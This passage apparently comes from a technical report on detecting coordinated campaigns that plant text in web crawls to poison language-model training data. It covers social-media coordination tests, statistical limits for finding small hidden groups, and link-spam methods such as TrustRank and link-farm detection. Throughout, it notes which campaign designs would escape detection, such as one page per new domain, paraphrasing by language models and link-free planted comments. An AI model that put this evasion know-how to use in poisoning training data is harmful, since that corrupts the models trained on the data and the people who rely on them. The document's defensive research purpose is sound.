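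Pooling all seven types of action made the problem worse. The median precision of the spectral method was between 0.04 and 0.22, depending on the null model, so at least 78% of the accounts in a typical group were controls. On average, the pairs in these groups had scores 1.5 to 3.8 times as high as the operation's pairs. Some of these controls may have been coordinating. Seckin and colleagues selected controls by hashtag, and they point out that a hashtag such as #crypto could bring in spammers, who would then be mislabeled as ordinary users. A dataset builder might want to remove the spammers too, but fans and activists would be in the same groups.

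### Accounts and domains

To use these methods on a crawl, a builder would replace accounts with registered domains and posts with pages. Pacheco and colleagues mention that three of them had already used similar text within short time windows to find networks of websites posing as independent news sources. But the methods don't always work in a new setting. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) applied them to 793,000 videos. They found suspicious groups using hashtag sequences, linked domains and posting times, but not using similar transcripts or replies to the same users.

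| On social media | In a crawl | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Registered domain | Fairly well, except on blogging services and for text injected into other people's sites |
| Shared link | Link in the page's source code | Well |
| Hashtag or repeated sentence | Rare phrase | Well, if the campaign repeats its wording |
| Shared image | Image address in the source code, or the image itself | Partly |
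| Similar usernames and profiles | Page template | Partly |
| Repost | Republished article | Partly |
| Time of posting | Fetch time or stated publication date | Badly |

**Links** are probably the most useful item. They gave the highest AUC of the five traits in Luceri and colleagues' Twitter tests, and the crawl records them. TF-IDF would give little weight to links that almost every site has, such as those to Facebook. A builder would also have to remove tracking codes from the addresses, as Elmas and colleagues did, and would still miss some matches. In the TikTok study, a group of 16 accounts used slightly different domains that all led to the same page promoting a film. A program that only read the source code would not match links to those domains. A campaign aimed at training data may also not need links.

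**Phrases** are available on every page, but similar text was the weakest trait in the Twitter tests. Those tests compared embeddings, which capture the subject of a text better than the position it takes, so exact phrases might work better. Pacheco and colleagues expected in 2020 that campaigns would use language models to paraphrase their posts. They chose hashtag sequences partly because a paraphrase would probably keep the hashtags. The equivalent for the pump campaign would be the details every version has to mention, such as the product's name and the odd claim about the competitor. The claim is the better clue because honest reviewers will also use the product's name.

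**Images** take more work to compare. The source code gives an image's address, but two sites can host the same picture at different addresses, so a builder would have to download both copies. Elmas and colleagues matched images by embedding. At their chosen cut-off, 98% of the matches were correct, they found 64% of the exact duplicates in their test sample, and no image connection was strong enough to survive their pruning.

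Shared templates can link sites whose texts have nothing in common. However, thousands of unrelated owners use the same free website designs, so only unusual details in the source code are good evidence of a link.

**Timing** is the main information lost in a web crawl. Crawl timestamps record when the crawler fetched a page, not when it was published, so a timing test would wrongly find coordination between sites that the crawler happened to visit together. A page may state a publication date, but its owner can enter any date, and it often omits the hour. Earlier captures can narrow down when a page appeared, though usually to a month at best. Of the five null models described above, the one by Silva and colleagues therefore fits a crawl best, because it needs only the items and how often each domain used them.

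None of the five solves the problem of domains with very few planted pages. The social-media studies leave out accounts with too few posts to compare. Silva and colleagues required ten posts, as did *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote and colleagues, 2026), which used the same 26 operations. Elmas and colleagues required five different items. If a campaign put 300 pages on 150 new domains, two on each, a ten-page minimum would exclude every one of those domains.

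If the builder drops the minimum, the similarity scores stop being useful. Suppose every page contributes one distinctive phrase of equal weight, and two domains of average size, 65 pages each, share a single planted phrase. Their similarity is 1/65, or about 0.015, far below any sensible cut-off. If each domain consists only of the planted page, their similarity is 1, but any two innocent one-page sites that carry the same notice also score 1.

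Reliable publication times wouldn't help much when two domains share only one item. With 100 random draws, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.01, and roughly 10,000 of a million independent pairs like this would reach it by chance. More draws could separate some of these pairs, but one short gap between two pages is still weak evidence of coordination.

Combining the links, phrases and images on a single page doesn't solve this problem, because someone who copies the page copies all of them together. Multiplying the three p-values would count one act of copying three times and make an innocent reprint look extremely suspicious. For a campaign with one page per domain, a coordination network therefore adds little to the text clustering of the previous section. It is more useful when the same domains share several different pages, such as a pump review in March and an unrelated story about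 a politician in June.

### Operations that platforms had already caught

All the accuracy figures for Twitter depend on the platform's list of removed accounts. If Twitter found those accounts partly because they acted alike, methods that look for the same similarity will seem more accurate than they are. Iannucci and colleagues suspect a similar bias. The null models that allow for the fewest innocent explanations recovered the operations best, so these accounts weren't imitating the timing of ordinary users. Operations that do imitate it may be missing from the data.

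The control accounts cause another distortion. The data includes every post by each operation account, sometimes spanning a decade, but at most 100 posts from each control account, all from around the dates when it used one of the operation's hashtags. Under the uniform-by-account null model, two accounts with ten-year histories are very unlikely to use a hashtag within an hour of each other, while two control accounts whose saved posts cover a single day could easily do so by chance. Some of the 0.40 and the 0.62 may come from how the researchers collected the data, and it's hard to tell how much.

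The labels are also broad. Twitter attributed accounts to an operation without recording which accounts worked together, and innocent posts made before an account was hijacked count as part of the operation.

Finally, these operations were high-volume. The 503 accounts in the Cuban operation made 4.8 million posts, or about 9,500 each. An operation whose accounts posted only twice each would have given Twitter much less evidence to detect it by, and the activity filters in these studies would have removed it before testing.

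## Mathematical limits on detecting a small coordinated group

The Twitter operations in the previous section were large and active, so tests on them can't show how small or loosely coordinated a group must be to escape every detection method. Statisticians have studied an abstract version of this question for more than a decade. Iannucci and colleagues applied this work to coordination and calculated how strong a group's signal must be for a test to detect it among a given number of accounts. A dataset builder can apply the same formulas to domains, although a crawl violates several of their assumptions.

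### The planted-submatrix problem

The model has *n* actors, which can be accounts or domains, and a score for each pair. Scores for unrelated pairs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The actors include a hidden group of *k*, and scores for pairs within that group have a mean of μ, the signal strength.

The scores can be arranged in a table with one row and one column per actor. If the group's *k* members were listed first, their scores would form a *k* × *k* block of higher numbers in one corner, but nobody knows which actors to list first. Mathematicians call finding this block the planted-submatrix problem. A group of three among ten actors accounts for 3 of the 45 pairs, but a group of 100 among 40 million domains accounts for only 4,950 of about 800 trillion pairs.

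Detection means deciding whether the table contains a group at all, and recovery means finding its members. Recovery is at least as hard as detection, and it can be partial. The survey *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures* (2018) distinguishes between doing better than random guessing and identifying nearly every member correctly. A dataset builder needs recovery, because knowing that a campaign exists somewhere in the crawl doesn't help to remove it.

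### Where the boundaries come from

The most thorough test calculates the average score of every possible group of *k* actors and picks the highest. Some innocent groups will have a high average by luck. A group contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so its average varies by chance with a standard deviation of 1/√(*k*(*k* − 1)/2). There are roughly e^(*k* ln(*n*/*k*)) possible groups, and the luckiest of that many will be about √(2*k* ln(*n*/*k*)) standard deviations above zero. Multiplying the two gives the signal at which a real group overtakes the luckiest innocent one:

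μ(search) = 2√(ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1))

Iannucci and colleagues also derived a limit for all tests, however long they run. They compared how probable any given table is with and without a hidden group, averaging over all the groups that might be there. For small groups, the limit is

μ(limit) = √(2 ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1))

Below this limit, the two kinds of table are so alike that any test's chances of a false alarm and of a miss add up to at least 0.34, compared with 1 for a coin flip. The limit is lower than the search boundary by a factor of √2, and for scores of this kind nobody has proved whether any test works between the two.

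The thorough search is useless in practice because there are far too many groups to check. Iannucci and colleagues therefore also consider two fast tests. The sum test just adds up all the scores in the table. Chance makes this total vary with a standard deviation of √(*n*(*n* − 1)/2), while the group raises it by μ*k*(*k* − 1)/2. The two are equal when

μ(sum) = √(2*n*(*n* − 1)) / (*k*(*k* − 1))

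At this boundary, the group shifts the total by only one standard deviation, so the test gives some information but is not yet reliable.

The spectral test gives every actor a weight, with the squares of all the weights adding up to 1. It multiplies each score by the weights of its row and column, adds up the results, and chooses the weights that make the total as large as possible. This maximum is the table's largest eigenvalue. In a large table of unrelated actors it is about 2√*n*. If the group's members share all the weight equally, their scores contribute about *x* = μ(*k* − 1). When *x* is above √*n*, the largest eigenvalue becomes about *x* + *n*/*x*, which is more than 2√*n*, so the group shows. When *x* is lower, the eigenvalue stays where it was. The boundary is therefore

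μ(spectral) = √*n* / (*k* − 1)

The sum test has the lower detection boundary only if the group has more than about √(2*n*) members, where *n* is the pool size. For a pool of 40 million, that is about 8,900 members.

Papers in this field divide signals into three regimes. *Detection and Recovery of Hidden Submatrices* (2023) calls a case *impossible* if all algorithms fail, *hard* if some test works but there is evidence that no fast one does, and *easy* if a fast test works. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, which may still be far too slow for a crawl. Iannucci and colleagues use the same three terms, with μ(limit) as the border between impossible and hard, and the lower of μ(sum) and μ(spectral) as the border between hard and easy.

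### An illustration with 40 million domains

The following numbers are only an illustration, because Iannucci and colleagues did not study websites. Suppose a campaign uses 100 domains and a builder compares all the domains in a crawl. Vaughan (2026), in *February 2026 Crawl and Web Graphs*, reports 37.1 million registered domains for that month's Common Crawl release, rounded here to 40 million. The table gives the boundaries for this pool and for smaller ones.

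| Domains in the pool | No reliable test below | Spectral test works above | Sum test works above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 0.51 | 64 | 5,700 |
| 1 million | 0.43 | 10.1 | 143 |
| 100,000 | 0.37 | 3.2 | 14.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The first boundary hardly depends on the size of the pool. In principle, 40 million domains contain enough information to reveal a group of 100 with a fairly weak signal. But the exhaustive search would have to check about 10⁶⁰² groups, and the spectral test requires a signal of 64. The strongest signal Iannucci and colleagues measured for any of the 26 Twitter operations was 15.1.

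Their scoring method could not produce a score of 64 because it capped scores at 20. It also compared real times with only 100 random draws, so two accounts that shared a single item could score at most 3.62. Even if every pair in a campaign shared one item and scored 3.62, the campaign would need about 1,750 domains before the spectral test could detect it in the full pool.

The spectral boundary falls quickly as the pool shrinks. Under the null model that spreads times evenly by action type, the average signal was 3.43. The spectral test can detect a group of 100 with that signal in a pool of up to about 115,000 domains. Under the other null models, chance accounts for more of the similarity, so the average signals are lower (2.57, 0.73 and 0.37) and the maximum pool sizes fall to about 65,000, 5,200 and 1,300 domains.

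A builder using such a test should therefore narrow down the candidates first. Going from 40 million domains to 115,000 means discarding 99.7% of them while keeping the campaign's domains. This may be realistic for a campaign about an obscure pump maker, which probably only a few thousand domains mention, but it is much harder when nobody has guessed the campaign's subject.

The filter also has to keep most of the group. If it loses half of the 100 domains, the remaining 50 can be detected only in a pool of up to about 28,000. The filter should use different evidence from the score, because if a builder selects domains for similar text and then scores them on text similarity, the scores will be high even without a campaign. Selecting by subject and then comparing links or page templates would be safer.

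### What "hard" means for a small group

A signal between 0.51 and 64 is called "hard" here only because the sum and spectral tests fail to find it, and other fast tests might succeed. Brennan, Bresler and Huleihel (2019), in *Universality of Computational Lower Bounds for Submatrix Detection*, analyse an even simpler test, which uses only the highest score in the table. For groups smaller than √*n*, it works once the signal is a large enough multiple of ln *n*, which grows much more slowly than √*n*.

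Under the model's formulas, detecting a group of 100 domains among 40 million requires a signal of about 4.6. At that signal, a threshold of 38 would give a false alarm in 1% of tables without a group and miss 1% of groups. Several Twitter operations had stronger signals.

This test works only if the most extreme scores are accurate. A score of 38 corresponds to a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁷. With 100 random draws per item, two domains would have to share at least 17 items to reach that score, and a low-volume campaign doesn't have 17 pages per domain. Iannucci and colleagues capped their scores at 20 because nobody has checked whether null models are accurate at such extreme values. In a pool of 40 million, about 600,000 unrelated pairs would exceed that cap by chance, so capping would make the highest score useless. Without a cap, the first pair of innocent mirror sites would probably trigger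 a false detection. The simple test shows that the spectral boundary isn't a fundamental limit on detection, but the test isn't practical to use.

The theoretical evidence for "hard" comes from the planted clique conjecture. It concerns a network of *n* nodes in which *k* chosen nodes are all linked to one another and a coin flip decides whether each other pair is linked. An exhaustive search can find this clique once *k* is above about 2 log₂ *n*, but if the conjecture is true, no fast algorithm can when *k* is well below √*n*. Brennan and colleagues show that a fast test for certain hidden blocks would also find such cliques, so no such test exists if the conjecture is true.

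For groups larger than √*n*, this argument supports the sum boundary well. For smaller groups, Iannucci and colleagues found that it applies to their scores only up to a signal of order 1/ln *n*. In a pool of 40 million, that is about 0.06, which is already in the impossible regime for a group of 100 domains. The conjecture therefore provides little evidence about the case that matters most here.

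The planted clique conjecture is still open. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026), decades of effort have produced no fast algorithm for cliques much smaller than √*n*, and *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) bases an encryption scheme on a version of the conjecture. But *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) notes that researchers using AI systems refuted several central hypotheses of this general kind within weeks. Those hypotheses were about different problems, but assuming that no fast algorithm exists is less safe than it was a year ago. This doubt doesn't extend to the impossible regime, because the proof there doesn't depend on computing time.

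### Recovery in each regime

Iannucci and colleagues compared these predictions with how well the spectral method recovered the Twitter operations. They calculated each dataset's regime from its number of accounts and the operation's size and signal. "No signal" means the operation's pairs scored no higher on average than independent pairs should.

| Null model | Impossible | Hard | Easy | No signal | Median F1 in easy datasets |
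|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform by action type | 6 | 25 | 168 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Uniform by account | 10 | 26 | 162 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Account activity | 51 | 24 | 107 | 17 | 0.46 |
| Item virality | 14 | 13 | 72 | 100 | 0.39 |

The median F1 was at most 0.04 in the hard and impossible datasets, so the regimes do separate success from failure. Even for "easy" operations, however, the method found only 34% to 38% of the accounts in the median case.

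The boundaries are also less exact than the formulas suggest. Under the four null models, 81 cases fell in the impossible regime, but in 22 of them the spectral method still found more of the operation's accounts than chance would explain. It did better on the 100 datasets with no signal under item virality than on the hard ones. There, its median F1 was 0.23, counting only the operation accounts present in each dataset. The method may have found a few closely coordinated accounts that an average can hide among many uncoordinated ones.

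The comparison is fairly weak evidence for the exact position of the boundaries, because operations with strong signals would be easier to recover under almost any theory. Measuring the signal also requires a list of the operation's accounts, so a builder can't use the comparison to tell which regime an unknown campaign is in. The formulas are more useful for planning, because a builder can use them to calculate how large a pool they could search for a campaign of an assumed size and strength.

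### Combining several kinds of evidence

If a group coordinates in several independent ways, adding the scores makes it easier to detect. Suppose there are *M* kinds of evidence, such as links, phrases, images and page templates, each with the same signal. The group's average total is *M* times its average for one kind, but the chance variation is only √*M* times as large, because high and low chance variations partly cancel out. The group therefore stands out √*M* times as clearly, and every boundary falls by a factor of √*M*. In a small simulation by Iannucci and colleagues, with groups of three to five among 30 actors, the boundary for the thorough search fell at almost exactly this rate.

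Using four kinds of evidence would lower the spectral boundary for 100 domains among 40 million from 64 to 32. Lowering it to 3.43 would take about 350 independent kinds, each as strong as the first, so shrinking the pool of domains is much more realistic.

Pooling the seven types of action helped less on the Twitter data than the theory predicts. The formula assumes that every pair of accounts has a score for all seven types, but the average pair had scores for only 1.34. Different accounts in an operation also used different types of action, so adding the scores diluted the strongest signal with weaker ones. Pooling put 18 to 23 of the 26 operations in the easy regime, depending on the null model, but each of those was already in that regime for at least one type of action on its own.

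Recovery was worse on the pooled data, where a search that knew the operation's size had a median F1 of 0.02 to 0.19, compared with 0.37 to 0.69 on the easy datasets for single types of action. This comparison is slightly unfair to the pooled data because they contain more accounts. However, the pooled regime depended less on the choice of null model, with all four models agreeing on 65% of operations, compared with 22% of the single-type datasets.

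The gain would probably be even smaller in a crawl, because links, phrases and images copied together from one page are not independent evidence. A shared publisher ID and a shared odd phrase are closer to independent, so combining two such clues may help more than adding another measure of textual similarity.

### Where a crawl departs from the model

The model assumes that every pair has a noisy score. Most pairs of domains share nothing distinctive, and Iannucci and colleagues give pairs with nothing in common a score of 0. These zeros add no noise, so they can lower the fast tests' boundaries. If one pair in a thousand had a nonzero score, and those pairs were spread evenly over the table, the noise would shrink by a factor of √1,000 and the spectral boundary for 40 million domains would fall from 64 to about 2. The group's average over all 4,950 of its pairs, including those that score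 0, would still have to exceed 2. Real scores are not spread evenly, because a few large sites share something with almost every other site. The boundary of 64 is therefore best read as the requirement for a complete table, and a table of rare shared items may be considerably easier to search.

When pairs of domains are sampled at random, each has a chance of only about (*k*/*n*)² of lying inside the group, which is 1 in 160 billion in the illustration. Huleihel, Mazumdar and Pal (2021), in *Random Subgraph Detection Using Queries*, proved for a similar problem that any test has to check on the order of (*n*/*k*)² log² *n* pairs, with a further factor that depends on the signal. Their fast method needs on the order of (*n*/*k*)³ log³ *n* pairs. It would not help in the illustration, where (*n*/*k*)³ alone is 80 times the number of pairs that exist. Huleihel (2026), in *Fundamental Limits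 of Query-Based Subgraph Detection*, extends this work to groups with other shapes. Some shapes are easier to find by counting each domain's connections, such as a few hubs connected to many other members. A campaign that links all its sites to one shop would have this shape. An index of rare phrases or links avoids random checking because it lists only the pairs that share one.

The independence assumption is less realistic. If domain A carries the same notice as B, and B the same as C, then A and C must also match. Innocent copying therefore creates blocks of high scores, whereas high scores in the model are isolated. Iannucci and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for pairs that share an account.

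The model also assumes that unrelated pairs average exactly 0, and small errors add up in a large table. Under the null model that is uniform by action type, the control accounts' median average was 0.055. If all pairs among 115,000 domains had that average, this would add about 6,300 to the largest eigenvalue, compared with 340 from a group of 100 with a signal of 3.43. Subtracting the average would remove an error that is the same everywhere, but not one concentrated among news sites or shops.

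The model assumes one uniform group and otherwise only noise. A campaign may instead consist of several clusters that have little in common, and each then has to be detectable on its own. The web also contains many innocent groups, such as hotel chains, so a test that only detects whether a group exists would raise an alarm on every crawl.

Identifying the members of a coordinated group can be impractical even when detecting the group is easy. For groups larger than √*n* with a signal between the sum and spectral boundaries, *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) reports that no known fast algorithm recovers the group, even partially. With 100 coordinated domains in a pool of 2,000, that range is roughly 0.29 to 0.45. A dataset builder could learn from the sum of the scores that some domains were probably coordinating, but have no practical way to identify them from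 the scores alone.

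## Evidence from search-engine research on link spam

A fast test has little chance of finding a hundred coordinated domains among 40 million unless other evidence first cuts the pool to about 115,000. Hyperlinks could provide some of that evidence. Crawls record them, they don't depend on how a page is worded, and twenty years ago researchers were searching for spam in link graphs of 30 to 50 million sites. However, someone planting text for a language model may need hardly any links, whereas search spammers needed a lot of them.

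### Why spammers built link farms

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, in *Web Spam Taxonomy*, define web spamming as an attempt to mislead search engines into ranking a page higher than it deserves. The usual motive is money, since a prominent page gets more visitors. Links became a target because search engines counted them as recommendations. PageRank, the best-known formula for this, gives page *p* the score

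r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N

The sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*, ω(q) is the number of pages that *q* links to, *N* is the number of pages in the graph, and α is normally 0.85. Every page gets a small fixed amount and passes on 85% of its score, divided equally among the pages it links to. Someone who owns thousands of worthless pages can therefore link them all to one shop's page, so that their fixed amounts add to its score. A group of sites built for this purpose is called a link farm.

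In a hypothetical web of eight sites, a university links to a newspaper and a hobby forum. The forum also links to the newspaper, and a spammer has posted a link to a link-farm site in one of its discussions. That site and two other farm sites link to one another and to a pump shop. The eighth site carries a single planted pump review and has no incoming or outgoing links. If a site without incoming links scores 1, the newspaper scores 2.0, the farm sites all score higher than the newspaper, and the shop scores highest at 3.4.

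### Spreading trust from vetted sites

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed a remedy based on the observation that good sites seldom link to spam. A person first vets a small set of seed sites. Only those seeds receive the fixed amount in the formula, and trust spreads from them through links. The table shows the eight sites' scores with the university as the only seed, scaled so that the university scores 1.

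| Site | Links to | PageRank | TrustRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | newspaper, forum | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Newspaper | – | 2.0 | 0.61 |
| Forum | newspaper, farm site 1 | 1.4 | 0.43 |
| Farm site 1 | farm sites 2 and 3, shop | 3.1 | 0.23 |
| Farm site 2 | farm sites 1 and 3, shop | 2.6 | 0.09 |
| Farm site 3 | farm sites 1 and 2, shop | 2.6 | 0.09 |
| Pump shop | – | 3.4 | 0.12 |
| Site with the planted review | – | 1.0 | 0 |

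The farm gets all its trust through the forum post. If a moderator deleted the post, the trust scores of the farm and the shop would drop to 0. The site with the planted review scores 0 either way, but so would a legitimate site that nobody links to.

The researchers tested the method on the index of AltaVista, then a major search engine, and grouped its pages into 31,003,946 sites. To choose seeds, they ranked sites by how much of the web a reader could reach from them, took the top 25,000 and dropped those missing from the major web directories. They examined 1,250 of the remaining 7,900 by hand and kept 178, each run by an identifiable institution or company.

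For the test, one researcher judged a further 1,000 sites, of which 748 were usable. Of the usable sites, 135 were spam. The team ranked all the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 bands, with few sites in the top bands and millions in the lowest. They then ranked the sites by TrustRank and divided them into bands of the same sizes. Spam made up almost 20% of the usable sample in the second-highest PageRank band and about half in the ninth and tenth. The top five TrustRank bands contained virtually no spam.

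TrustRank is therefore good at identifying prominent sites that are good, but it poorly separates good sites from spam among the rest. With a cut-off below the tenth band, 86% of the sampled sites above the cut-off were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and 45% of the good sites fell below it. A dataset builder who kept only trusted sites would lose a lot of honest text, probably from small sites in particular.

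The method also can't rank the 13,197,046 sites (43%) that had no incoming links. Gyöngyi and colleagues thought this didn't matter much because a search engine puts such sites near the bottom of its results anyway. That is reasonable for a search engine, but a model can train on an unlinked page as readily as on any other if the crawler finds it and the filters pass it.

Good sites sometimes link to bad ones. Besides forum posts, the researchers describe "honey pots", spam sites that offer something useful, such as copied software manuals, to attract honest links. DFRLab and CheckFirst counted links from Wikipedia to 162 Pravda sites, so a builder who chose Wikipedia as a seed would pass some trust to those sites. Each would get only a tiny share because Wikipedia links to so many others.

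### Hosts that link to the same places

A search for link farms can also start without any vetted sites. Gibson, Kumar and Tomkins (2005), in *Discovering Large Dense Subgraphs in Massive Graphs*, looked for groups of hosts with unusually similar outgoing links. In the small web, farm sites 1 and 2 link to four different sites in total, and both link to two of these, farm site 3 and the shop, so their Jaccard similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. The university and the forum link to three sites in total and have one in common, so their similarity is 0.33.

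The algorithm avoids comparing all pairs by using the same trick as near-duplicate removal, with links in place of word sequences:

1. It hashes each host's outgoing links and turns the four smallest values into a fingerprint. It does this with 16 different hash functions.
2. For each fingerprint, it lists the hosts that have it.
3. It treats each of these lists as it treated the links, and makes 16 new fingerprints from the hosts on the list.
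4. It joins first-round fingerprints that share a second-round one, and reports the hosts behind each joined set as a group.

Two hosts with half of their links in common have about a 64% chance of sharing a first-round fingerprint. The second round is necessary because many unrelated hosts link to the same few popular sites, such as Adobe and Microsoft, and without it one shared fingerprint would merge them.

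Gibson and colleagues ran this method on a 2004 IBM crawl of 2.1 billion pages, about as many as a Common Crawl release has now. The graph had over 50 million hosts and 11 billion links, and they report that a single machine with modest resources can handle graphs of this size. Computing requirements are therefore unlikely to stop a dataset builder from trying it. The crawl contained almost 64,000 groups of at least 100 hosts, and several hundred of at least 10,000.

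The researchers examined 100 of the sites that these groups linked to most and found that 88 were link spam. This figure doesn't measure the method's precision, because they picked sites at the centre of the groups and left out those that several groups linked to, which probably removed many innocent ones. Deleting every group member would have removed more than half of the hosts in the crawl. The researchers also checked 100 random groups and judged all of them to be truly interlinked, which rules out coincidence but not a shared interest.

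They also followed 400 of the groups' central sites from June to October 2004. Many hardly changed, but others gained links rapidly, and these were typically link farms. A typical site in their comparison sample grew by only about 10% between June and September. A builder might use growth between crawls to rank groups for inspection, and can measure it with Common Crawl's successive web graphs.

A campaign on 150 domains would be large enough for this algorithm, which at one of its stricter settings missed groups of fewer than about 24 hosts. But the campaign's sites would also have to share enough links. A site whose only outgoing link leads to the pump shop can't produce a four-link fingerprint. With one-link fingerprints, the algorithm would group the campaign's sites, but it would also group every set of honest sites that link to a page in common.

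### Outliers and neighbours

Some spam could be detected without searching for groups. In *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics*, Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2004) plotted the distributions of page properties across the web and found that extreme values were very often due to spam. According to *Using Statistics to Detect Search Engine Optimization Spam* (2011), a blog summary of the paper, they used 150 million addresses crawled repeatedly and a separate crawl of 429 million pages. In hand-checked samples, 61 of 751 pages from the first set (8.1%) and 37 of 535 from the second (6.9%) were spam.

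A patent application by the same three researchers, *Content evaluation* (Manasse, Fetterly and Najork, 2006), explains the measurements:

- *Host names.* Programs that invent names tend to produce long ones with many dots, dashes and digits.
- *Names per server.* Thousands or millions of host names at one IP address suggest automatic generation, though a site that gives every member a personal address looks the same.
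- *Host-machine ratio.* This is the number of different host names a page links to, divided by the number of different machines behind them. A page that seems to recommend 60 sites but leads to only three machines has a ratio of 20.
- *Link counts.* A page can have an abnormal number of incoming or outgoing links.
- *Uniformity.* Pages made from one template may all have nearly the same number of words.
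- *Change.* Each new download of a page can be compared with the last.

The last measure works on pages that a program rewrites at each visit, so it might also catch crawler tarpits. The team found a large amount of spam on a handful of German web servers while studying how pages change. Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2005) explain in *Detecting Phrase-Level Duplication on the World Wide Web* that programs had assembled these pages from a large collection of grammatical German sentences. A campaign today could avoid repeating sentences by having a language model write new ones each time. If it also uses ordinary domain names and leaves its pages unchanged, none of the six measurements is likely to expose it.

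Later work combined a page's own properties with those of its neighbours. In *Know your neighbors* (2007), Castillo, Donato and colleagues classified hosts as spam or normal using both their content and their links. They tested the system on WEBSPAM-UK, a public collection of British web pages with labels from human reviewers. They improved the initial predictions by grouping hosts by their links and giving each group its majority label, by spreading predicted labels along the links, and by retraining the classifier with the neighbours' predicted labels as extra information. If a classifier had recognised farm sites 1 and 3 but missed farm site 2, any of these steps could correct the mistake.

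In *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs*, Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024) found a similar benefit for news sites. They used 3,211 news domains that reviewers had rated for reliability. The best classifier that considered each domain separately had an F1 of 0.76. A neural network that also used linked domains reached 0.82, although the two had almost the same accuracy. Both projects needed thousands of labelled examples, which don't exist for campaigns against training data.

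### Finding unreliable news sites by their links

Research on news sites is closer to the present problem because the sites' operators wanted to persuade people as well as rank well. For *Mutual Hyperlinking Among Misinformation Peddlers*, Sehgal, Peshin and colleagues (2021) collected links from 874 domains that fact-checkers and similar sources had listed for misinformation and from 888 popular, trustworthy domains. Of the links on the misinformation domains' front pages, 17.9% led to other domains on the misinformation list. The figure for the trustworthy domains was 0.6%. The difference may be partly due to using popular sites for comparison, since small honest sites on a shared subject probably link to each other often too.

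In a drawing of this network, the researchers noticed eight domains, including food.news and medicine.news, that nearly all linked to one another. Registration records showed that one company owned all eight. Following links one level deeper revealed a network of 102 domains with the same owner. Another three domains, all linked to each other, were registered to three different companies but belonged to one person, so the links there were better evidence of common control than the registrations.

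Links can equally well connect people who merely agree. Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric (2021), in *No Calm in The Storm*, looked for websites about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory. They started with 90 known sites and found about 3,000 others that exchanged links with them. To choose which to inspect, they scored pairs of sites by the overlap of their connections:

SSC(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / min(|X|, |Y|)

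Here X and Y are the sets of sites connected to each of the two sites being compared. The researchers checked the 600 best candidates by hand and found 324 QAnon sites. These included blogs, shops and discussion sites spread over 75 hosting providers and several countries, so the overlap mostly reflected a shared subject. Very small sites are a problem too, since a site with one connection scores 1 against any site that shares it.

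Carragher and colleagues automated most of the search. They identified the ten domains that linked most to each of 1,179 known unreliable domains. They treated a linking domain as suspicious if it linked to at least three of the unreliable ones, with at least 400,000 links in total, and found 270 such domains. They then collected other sites that these domains linked to and filtered them with classifiers.

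| Step | Domains left |
|---|---|
| Sites that the suspicious domains link to | 11,600 |
| Classified as news | 6,900 |
| Also classified as unreliable | 3,400 |
| Also classified as politically extreme | 2,000 |

Two reviewers checked 200 of the final 2,000 sites and found that 47% frequently published misinformation. Most of the rest weren't news sites. Of the news sites in the sample, 83% were unreliable.

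A list of 11,600 domains is small enough for the statistical tests in the previous section. By the spectral formula, detecting a group of 100 domains in a pool of that size requires a signal of only about 1.1, compared with 64 in the full crawl. So if a known network had promoted a campaign's domains, this method could make the rest of the search feasible. However, it only considers domains with at least 10,000 incoming links, which would exclude a new domain with two pages. The researchers set this minimum because most dead sites fell below it, but more than 500 live ones did too.

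The researchers also observe that incoming links often outlast the content they were meant for. They found domains that once published misinformation but now host unrelated content. An actor who buys an expired domain also benefits from links that remain in place.

### Does a planted page need links?

A page can't influence a model if the crawler never fetches it, and links affect which pages Common Crawl fetches. As Baack describes, the archive ranks domains by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily other domains can reach them through links:

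H(v) = Σ 1/d(u, v)

The sum covers every other domain *u*, and d(u, v) is the smallest number of links from *u* to *v*. A domain that can't reach *v* adds nothing. In the small web, the three farm sites are one link away from the pump shop, the forum is two away and the university is three away. The shop scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or 3.83, and the newspaper scores 2. The score doesn't depend on whether the linking domains are trusted, so a link farm can raise a site's score.

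On the real web, however, a link farm is an inefficient way to raise a domain's score. Suppose 60 million domains are each three links away from a well-known newspaper, giving it a score of 20 million. Any domain the newspaper links to is at most four links away from those 60 million, so it scores at least 15 million. A hundred farm sites that nobody links to would add at most 100. An actor trying to attract the crawler would gain much more from a single link on a well-connected site, such as a directory entry, a sponsored article or a forum post.

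Common Crawl also reads sitemaps, which are lists of a site's pages provided for crawlers. The Pravda network's English-language site has one. But a crawler normally has to find a site before it can read its sitemap, so a new domain probably still needs a link from another site. One link doesn't guarantee a visit. The web graph for June to August 2026 lists 119.7 million domains, while the August crawl has pages from only 33.1 million.

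An owned-domain campaign may therefore leave as little as one incoming link per domain. If each link comes from a different, ordinary website, there is no dense group for an algorithm to find. The pattern is much clearer if the actor saves effort by linking the sites to each other or announcing them all on one page. It is also much clearer if every planted review links to the shop, because 150 unrelated domains that suddenly link to an obscure pump maker are easy to notice by comparing two successive web graphs. Sehgal and colleagues expect operators to add decoy links to respectable sites, which would dilute the overlap between two campaign sites but would not remove the links to the shop.

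In third-party injection, the actor doesn't have to attract the crawler, because the victim's page already has its own links. TrustRank would score the page as before. An actor who only wants a model to learn a claim can plant it as a plain-text comment, which leaves no trace in the web graph. A spammer who wanted a higher rank had to include a link. At the HalfLife rates, 250 surviving documents require about 6,500 comments, and a link to the same shop in all of them would be conspicuous.

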